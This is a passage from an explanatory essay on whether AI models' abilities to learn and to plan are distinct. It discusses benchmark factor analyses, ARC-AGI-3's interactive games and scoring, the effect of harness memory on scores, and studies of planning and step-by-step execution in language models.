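The second component was only borderline significant, meaning it was barely larger than the components found in random data of the same shape. Most models have not taken most of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the scores of the most similar models. This method would probably hide any unusual weakness a model had on a test it never took.

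*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between answering questions and acting. Ten models took three static tests, in which the model reads a long text and answers at once, and also did long agentic tasks, mostly searching the web, fixing software or using tools over many turns. The paper reports a consistently weak link between the two kinds of test. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on the static tests but came sixth on the agentic tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth on the static tests and second on the agentic tasks.

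They measured the link in an unusual way, by checking for every pair of models whether a large gap on one test went with a large gap on the other, regardless of which model was ahead. An ordinary correlation between the averages they report is about 0.46. With only ten models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.85, so we can't tell from these data whether models that read long texts well also tend to act well.

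### A model with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four, using the compensatory formula. They also included human test-takers at several levels, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- Fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles such as ARC
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning
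- Agentic capabilities, for long tasks in software and other remote work
- "Legacy QA", for older question-and-answer tests

This is the most direct evidence in the data on learning and planning, because ARC puzzles test learning and the agentic tasks require planning. The four-ability version also predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than the one-ability version did.

The result rests on very little data, however. Only about 6% of the table was filled in, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different positions to the human groups and to 18 of the models, and the models' positions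 differed only in agentic capabilities.

The human scores may also be part of the reason the abilities looked separate. Most people find ARC puzzles easy and do little better than chance on postgraduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ability can't explain why people outscore these models on one test and score below them on the other. This difference between people and models could make fluid intelligence look like a distinct ability even if the models that were best at ARC puzzles were also best at everything else. To predict how well a model plans from how well it learns, we need to know how the two abilities vary together among models.

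The researchers also tried the noncompensatory formula but didn't get a definite answer. That formula may suit long projects better, but these data are too sparse to test it.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Suppose that pupils at some school who do well in French also tend to do well in mathematics. We can't tell from the marks alone whether this is because some pupils are more able than others or because some parents pay for tutors in every subject.

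Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general dimension in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which improves its performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

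The history of AI has examples that suggest a contingent link between abilities and others that suggest a deep one. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, as we would expect if the link were contingent. Language models trained only to predict text from the web overtook programs built for particular language tasks, which seems to fit a deep link better.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since work on agentic coding evidently didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training material for particular industries. Paying separately for so many specialities would be odd if one underlying ability determined performance in all of them. The spending isn't decisive evidence, though, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance in others,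 and developers could be buying the material partly for that reason.

Yudkowsky's view of learning and planning resembles the deep explanation, and Ngo's is closer to the contingent one. But neither has to take a position on every ability. Learning and planning could be deeply connected to each other but not to vision, or developers might have to work on planning separately even if everything else improved together. Knowing which explanation fits the benchmarks as a whole therefore wouldn't tell us which one fits learning and planning.

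To tell the explanations apart, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. For example, a tester could invent a board game with strange rules and give it to 30 models released in the same few months. If the deep explanation is right, the models with the highest general scores should play best. If the contingent explanation is right, general scores should predict results poorly, and the best players may be models that happened to train on similar games.

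Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which games are unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so a researcher who looked only at well-known benchmarks might overestimate how common exceptions to the general pattern are.

The training experiment in the earlier table of predictions would be a more direct test. If extra practice at learning also raised a model's planning scores, that would suggest a deep link between these two abilities, regardless of how other abilities are related.

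### Where are the learning tests?

Few of these datasets test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule, and test labels can be misleading. Ilić and Gignac included three tests of "fluid reasoning", another name for fluid intelligence. One asks the model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and another consists of school arithmetic problems. A model could do well on both using what it absorbed in training, so neither tests learning well.

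| Data | Tests of learning a new rule | Tasks that take planning |
|---|---|---|
| The ten benchmarks analysed by Haznitrama and colleagues | None | Two agentic benchmarks |
| The second component found by Epoch AI | None among the benchmarks with large weights | Several agentic benchmarks |
| The 19 tasks analysed by Kearns | None | Short reasoning problems only |
| The comparison by Li and colleagues | A small part of one reading test | Long agentic tasks |
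| The four-ability model | ARC puzzles | Long agentic tasks |

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three further tests, two of which come close to testing learning. The first is Raven's matrices, in which the model sees a grid of patterns with one missing and must work out the rule that completes it. The second is a version of the card-sorting test used with patients with frontal lobe damage, in which the sorting rule changes. In the third, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens without repeating itself. The models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests that learning isn't entirely separate from general capability.

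The picture version of Raven's matrices didn't fit this pattern. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's puzzles. At first sight, the picture version seems to measure an ability to learn abstract rules that ordinary benchmarks miss.

The evidence is thin, though. The 0.87 comes from six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the other five scored 10% or less. The picture puzzles may also test vision, since a model that misreads the shapes can't find the rule, however good it is at learning. GPT-5 solved about 28% of them, compared with 54% of a multiple-choice version made from text.

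Pure planning tests are almost as scarce. The agentic benchmarks mix planning with execution, tool use and knowledge of software, and planning itself may involve more than one ability. Epoch AI's data include chess puzzles, which take some lookahead. An exploratory analysis grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models scored on them. It put the chess puzzles with programming and office work, but the ARC puzzles in a mixed group that included METR's long tasks. Many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, so this grouping could easily change with more data.

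## What happened when the ARC puzzles became interactive games?

Chollet's ARC puzzles began as a test of learning, but the latest version also requires planning. Several models have taken both versions, so their scores are some of the most direct evidence on whether the two abilities go together.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the puzzles are based on a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. (ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop started to run the tests.) Efficiency depends on what the system already knew, how much experience of the task it needed, and how different the task is from anything it has met.

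Suppose two people end up playing a card game equally well. One needed 3 practice hands and the other 300, so the first looks like the better learner. But if the first has played an almost identical game for years, we can infer very little from the 3 hands about how well that person learns.

To keep the comparison fair, the puzzles rely only on what people know from birth or learn very early, such as that objects persist and can collide, or what it means to be inside a shape. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

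### Puzzles with examples, games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill in any closed outline. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) puzzles take more steps of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version. In both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle-maker chooses the examples and the solver has no actions to plan.

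For years, developers made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 by training larger models on more text. The big improvement came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could take this as a sign that even a learning test rewards something like planning, since such a model can test a possible rule on the examples and drop it if it fails. But the model is choosing among rules rather than sequences of actions, so this is at most a kind of search related to planning.

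ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an AI system in a small video game. On each turn the system sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and picks an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the keys do or what completes a level, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the system had to learn in the earlier ones. The system can restart a level, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting counts as an action and that the system cannot return to an earlier level.

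The Foundation lists four components of what the games test:

- **Exploration:** acting in order to get information.
- **Modelling:** turning observations into a world model.
- **Goal-setting:** working out what to aim for without instructions.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a route to the goal and carrying it out, with corrections along the way.

So most of the list is about learning. A planning test like the block puzzle supplies the rules and the goal, but in these games the system has to discover both before it can plan. Exploration can itself require planning, as in the building with doors that lock behind you. The last component combines planning with execution, so a system that finds the right route but presses a wrong key fails it, as does one that never finds the route.

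The Foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that an average person would solve them all. A typical successful attempt took about eight minutes.

### Counting actions

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline:

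level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The second system would get nothing on the official leaderboard, because the Foundation saves money by stopping a system once it has used five times the human baseline. The lowest possible leaderboard score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

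Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 21. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 29%. The overall score is the average across games.

Only actions in the game affect the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this strongly favours thinking over trial and error, because each exploratory action lowers the score. A system that has worked out the rules could search through a million imagined moves, as a chess program does, without lowering its score.

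The Foundation changed the rules within weeks. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report from the launch, the baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players, and a system got no extra credit for beating it. By April the baseline was the middle player among those who finished the level, and a system could earn up to 115% on a level. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 15 and 20 actions. A system that takes 20 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule, where the baseline was 10 actions, and scores 49% under the new one, where it is 14.

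(The formula in the Foundation's paper limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. That is probably a slip, because the text of the paper gives 115%, and so does the formula in *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the same games.)

The new rules hardly helped the leading models. Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, passing Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 0.37% to 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Neither rule change can lower a score, so something else must have differed too, perhaps the action limit or the run itself.

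### The same models on both kinds of test

By the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 98%. On ARC-AGI-3's interactive games, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that scandalously low, but also scandalously high because it was about 20 times the score of OpenAI's previous model. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a further fourfold increase.

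| Model | Date of ARC-AGI-3 score | Puzzles with examples | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 98% on ARC-AGI-1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 | 30.2% |

The percentages in the last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the older tests give full marks for a correct answer and the games deduct marks for wasted actions. But models can still be compared within each column. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 did equally well on ARC-AGI-1, while Opus 5 scored about 80 times higher on ARC-AGI-3.

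This shows that solving the puzzles almost perfectly doesn't guarantee doing well in the games. The two models may still have differed in how well they learn, since a test on which both get nearly everything right can't reveal such a difference.

The scores kept climbing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the model in September, using ARC Prize's Standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the same harness by December.

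### Were these good learners that couldn't plan?

The scores from March seem to fit the view that learning and planning are separate. Models that could infer a rule from three examples did very badly when they had to act, and developers then trained them to act. On this reading, developers had to add the ability to plan separately.

The records of the games don't support that very well, because they show models failing before planning could matter. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models seized on a resemblance to something familiar. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions testing that theory. In other runs, a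 model beat a level without learning the game. One of ARC Prize's examples is Opus 4.7, which got through the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions.

These are failures of learning. The models could learn from examples that a puzzle-maker picked to make the rule clear, but not from evidence they had to collect themselves. So the gap in March is better evidence for a division within learning than for a division between learning and planning. It also somewhat supports Gwern's point that choosing your own data is a skill, though it doesn't show that a system with this skill would learn better from data chosen by others.

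The steep climb during 2026 might still suggest that some missing ability suddenly appeared. It needn't have. Suppose a system completes a game only if all four components work, and each works independently with the same probability, p. The system's chance of success is then p⁴:

| Chance that each component works | Chance that all four work |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 66% |

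The right-hand column is close to the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The match is partly luck, because the components surely aren't independent and a score isn't a probability of success. But steady improvement in every component can look like a sudden jump on a test that requires all of them at once.

### Forgetting between moves

The models may already have had abilities that the test failed to show, but the squared scoring formula can't explain much of the result. A completed level earns at least 4% of its full credit, so Opus 4.6's total of 0.50% means it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. Even with full credit for every level it completed, regardless of efficiency, it would have scored at most 12.5%.

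Memory is a much better explanation, at least for the later models. The official set-up at launch gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and carried only its written reply over to the next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol does most of its reasoning before it writes the reply, so the set-up discarded most of its reasoning after each action. The model then had to work out its plan again before the next action, and may have come up with a different one.

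In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described what happened when the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material to save space. In one game where no leading model had got past level 1 on the official leaderboard, it completed all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the overall score at 38.3%, compared with 7.8% officially. (That is nearly five times as high, while OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.)

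ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model's reasoning also survives from one turn to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. The gap between them is large for every model with both scores:

| Model | Only notes kept | Reasoning kept |
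|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results for GPT-6 Astra show the effect of memory more clearly. ARC Prize ran it at several levels of effort, which control how long it reasons. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. When its reasoning was kept between turns, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at the maximum. Longer reasoning seems to have made up for some of what the model lost between turns, so it made little difference when the model lost less.

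Like the patient in the bakery, a model that forgets a good ten-move plan after the first move will look like a bad planner to anyone who reads the score as evidence about planning.

Memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The models themselves must have improved a great deal. With reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed most of the test in July, while GPT-6 Astra almost completed it in September. With only notes kept, the best score rose from below 1% in March to 81.2% in December. We can't tell from these comparisons how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done in March if its reasoning had been kept.

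### When the harness does the work

A harness can supply memory and tools, organise a model's planning, and control when the model is called. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* points out that the benchmark doesn't specify any of this. In an extreme case, the Foundation released a harness that does no learning or planning but scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from people.

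The Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, which The Decoder's launch report described as a known game. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that success on games a harness's designers have seen doesn't transfer to games they haven't.

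The example doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because TR87 isn't one of the three games, which were ls20, ft09 and vc33. So the harness apparently worked on one unseen game and failed on another. The Duke harness lets the model run code to search its action history. Opus 4.6 may have lacked that ability in TR87, while something else stopped it in BP35. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and work out a solution to at least one game on which it officially scored zero.

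Giving a model a complete history that it can search with code was evidently a good idea. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, and co-authors won the top paper prize for it in December. NVIDIA similarly reports raising Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with its own agent system, though on the public games, which the Foundation made easier than the private ones.

Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for comparing products, but readers still can't tell from the score how much of the remembering or planning a general-purpose harness did.

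### Did developers train for the tests?

The remaining possibility is that developers targeted both kinds of test, which would make the scores weaker evidence about learning or planning in general. The Foundation thinks this has happened with the older puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

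A developer doesn't need the secret puzzles to do this. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The extra training data gives the model skill in advance, which Chollet calls "buying" skill, so a correct answer depends less on learning during the test.

The Foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games different from the public ones. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that training on similar games could explain part of its gain. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence for that explanation. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which looks more like recognition than discovery. In another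 that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

ARC Prize instead credits the gain to stronger logical reasoning. It observed Opus 5 translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections, which it had not seen a model do before. Both explanations could be right, because practice on many games might well teach a model to reason better about them. Witness is also one person's benchmark, and its results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

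The open competition tests purpose-built systems, which have to run without internet access on a single graphics processor. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the previous year's best score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24%. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced a winning score of 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.40 points behind, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

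Tufa Labs was also second on ARC-AGI-2, so the same two teams took the top two places in both competitions. This does not show that systems which learn well also plan well, because a team can build a different system for each competition, and a talented team will tend to do well in both. The same problem arises on a larger scale with commercial developers.

Of the three explanations, lost memory has the best evidence, because ARC Prize changed the harness while keeping the model the same. Lost memory accounts for gaps of 30 to 60 points in the later models. Better models account for most of the rest, and outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from training aimed at games like these. The claim that the models of early 2026 were good learners held back by poor planning has the least support, because the replays show that they often hadn't learned the game.

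### Which component failed?

Suppose a level takes at least 8 actions for someone who knows the rules, and the human baseline is 10. System A spends 12 actions learning how the game works, then finishes in the minimum 8. System B learns how the game works in 2 actions but takes 18 more to finish. Both use 20 actions and score 25%, although A's weakness is exploration and B's is planning.

The p⁴ example has the same problem. A score of about 6% could mean that each of the four components works half the time, or that three never fail and the fourth works 6% of the time. A developer would want to improve these two systems in very different ways.

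Researchers who use the benchmark disagree about what holds systems back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its full title that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", but the Foundation takes Opus 4.6's success on TR87 as evidence that perception isn't what limits the leading models. Both could be right if small systems and leading models fail for different reasons, but the total score can't show whether they do.

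Scores for individual levels help a little in telling poor learning from poor planning. A system that can't finish level 1 probably hasn't understood the basic controls. If it easily completes five levels but fails the sixth, poor planning is a more likely cause. However, later levels also combine rules in new ways, so the system may have misunderstood how those rules interact.

Another approach is to read what the model writes as it plays. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its actions. A tester can check these written world models. If the rules are wrong, the model has failed to learn the game, and if they are right but its route is bad, it has failed to plan.

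Writing the rules down may also help Astra itself, much as having the map in the prompt helped the Gemini models in Lepori and colleagues' grid experiment. ARC Prize's observations don't test whether it does.

Reading transcripts also has limits, because a model's notes may not include everything that determines its moves. The Provider Adapter harness, with which Astra did best, also preserves part of the record, the model's reasoning, in a form that readers can't interpret. Tests that isolate one component avoid the need to guess from transcripts by supplying the other components.

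A high score on the games is easier to interpret than a low one. A system can't complete nearly all of them if it lacks a component, unless the harness supplied that component or training made it unnecessary. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so its exploration, modelling and planning must have worked together well. But people typically finish these games in about eight minutes, whereas the manager's project lasts a month.

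## When an AI fails a long task, is planning what failed?

Suppose the manager gives an AI agent a month to move a small company to a new office, and on the first morning there the internet doesn't work. The obvious conclusion is that the agent planned badly. But at least five different failures could have led to the same result:

| Cause | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Bad plan | It left ordering the line until the week of the move, although installation takes three weeks |
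| Slip in execution | It planned to order the line in time, but typed the wrong date into the form |
| Lost memory | It meant to confirm the appointment in week two, but by then it had no record of the appointment |
| Failure to learn from feedback | The installer cancelled twice, and the agent booked the same installer again |
| Knowing without acting | It wrote "I must order the line today", then spent the day comparing desks |

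Only the bad plan is a failure to work out where actions lead. The manager can't tell from the dead connection which failure occurred, and a tester can't tell from a benchmark that records only success or failure. One failure can also cause another. An agent that has forgotten the two cancellations can't learn from them, so its next plan will rely on the same installer.

### How small slips add up

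In the earlier example of 100 dependent steps, the chance of finishing was about 37% at 99% reliability per step and about 90% at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing falls to s when the task has about this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Steps the agent gets right | Task length at which it finishes half the time |
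|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | About 693 steps |
| 99.99% | About 6,931 steps |

Agents that score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps look almost the same, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. Fixing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them, so an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that gets 0.1% wrong.

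So an agent with a perfect plan can fail most long tasks. But the formula assumes that the chance of a slip is the same at every step, and Sinha and colleagues found that this isn't true for many models.

### Following a ready-made plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by supplying the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −28. The model didn't have to decide what to look up or in what order, because it was given the word for each turn.

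Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task was no harder for the smaller ones at the start.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of errors with another error. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering remained as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

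In another experiment, the researchers gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error every 10,000 steps and Gemini one every 540. The comparison is rough because a model can add up parts of a list separately rather than follow a strict chain of steps.

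Sinha and colleagues think other researchers have mistaken execution failures for failures of reasoning. In one well-known set of experiments, models failed puzzles once they became long enough. But the models had followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, so they evidently had the plan.

### Language models against planning programs

Language models don't necessarily plan well. The models available in 2023 did badly on PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released that year. Its block puzzles have at most five blocks, which can form 501 arrangements, and no puzzle needs more than 16 steps.

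In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The language models had to write out a complete plan without tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, for up to 30 minutes on each problem. They also disguised the problems by replacing every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

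The table compares the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, with the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were 45 problems of each kind.

| Problem | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
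| Directing rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Progress was fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. When the names were disguised, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably came from training GPT-5 on problems that require reasoning. The claim that language models can't plan relies on results from models that are now several generations old.

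Gemini may have seen similar problems in training, but recognising them doesn't seem to explain its score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem even when the names were disguised, noticing, for example, that a puzzle full of random strings was really Sokoban. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer problems among those four kinds, and also seven fewer among the other four.

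A better reason for caution is that Gemini solved some of the problems with a simple recipe. In the block puzzle, it often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This works for any number of blocks, moves each block at most twice, and doesn't require foreseeing which moves will get in the way of later ones. The test accepted any working plan, however long, so the recipe got full marks. Language models did best on problems with repetitive solutions, such as the sandwiches and the spanners. Sokoban has no such recipe, since a single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved a third of the Sokoban problems, while the conventional planner solved about half.

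These scores also depend on execution. To write a valid plan of several hundred steps, a model has to keep track of every block or package as it goes, so a failure could come from poor planning or poor execution, though a success is evidence of both abilities. The two experiments suggest that these abilities needn't improve together. Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out only 120 steps of the adding task, compared with 2,176 for GPT-5, but it solved 161 of the planning problems to GPT-5's 205. With the names disguised, it solved 142 and GPT-5 solved 152. This compares only two models, and the two scales aren't comparable, but poor execution didn't prevent Gemini 2.5 Pro from planning fairly well.

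### One box in a corridor

A planning test can accidentally measure something else. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplified Sokoban until it was nearly trivial. The player stands at one end of a straight corridor and the goal is at the other, with one box between them. The solution is to keep moving the same way until the box reaches the goal. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long, each in four orientations.

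The models became much less accurate once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and on long corridors they failed almost completely. A corridor requires almost no planning, but the model has to get the exact number of moves right. The models tended to move in the right direction and stop in the wrong place. Monti and colleagues put most of the errors down to miscounting, although they suggest in the abstract that there is a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

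Their second experiment makes this fairly clear. They gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planner, so the model only had to describe the puzzle in the planner's language for the planner to solve. The descriptions had syntax errors in only seven of 320 attempts. Accuracy improved a little, but the model still often failed because it described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner correctly solved the wrong puzzle. Poor planning can't explain those failures, because a reliable program did the planning.

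### Two abilities inside planning

Planning may not be a single ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three families (Qwen, Gemma and Granite) 1,040 questions about 13 planning settings, with 130 questions of each of eight types. They then used item response theory to find out how many abilities were needed to explain the results.

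Two abilities best explained the results. Huang and colleagues call the first *operational reasoning*, which means judging single steps. In the earlier block puzzle, where C is on top of A and B is by itself, this includes working out whether you can pick up A now (you can't, because C is on it) and what the arrangement will be after you move C to the table. They call the second *structural enumeration*, which means surveying everything that could happen rather than only the next move. This includes working out whether you can ever reach an arrangement with no block on the table, and what has to be true at some point in every solution, such as nothing being on top of A.

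The two abilities responded very differently to the usual ways of improving a model:

| Change | Effect on judging single steps | Effect on surveying possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning step by step | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Working in an agent harness with scratch files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

On this scale, if a model has a 50% chance of success on an ability, a one-unit rise increases that chance to about 73%. So larger models and longer reasoning helped a great deal with single steps, but they barely improved the ability to survey possibilities, or even made it worse.

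The best-fitting formula was noncompensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. It correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a single-ability formula. A two-ability formula that added the strengths together did no better than the single-ability one. The 1.4-point improvement is small, but the different responses to size are hard to explain with one ability.

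It is less certain what the second ability consists of. Huang and colleagues tested their interpretation by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable arrangements. Its accuracy on questions about whether something was reachable rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly. The complete list made no real difference on questions about what must happen in every solution (53.8% without it, 52.3% with it), although these also depend mainly on the second ability. A general-purpose memory of earlier attempts raised the score on those questions to 65.4%.

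The models were also small. The largest had 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, and Huang and colleagues note that the second ability, noticing dead ends, might appear in larger systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans don't settle whether it does. Its method for stacking blocks needs only the ability to judge single steps, and its results were weaker on Sokoban, which probably needs both abilities. If the second ability doesn't improve in the leading models, a developer could report steady gains on planning tests while its model remained poor at noticing dead ends.

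### A year in business

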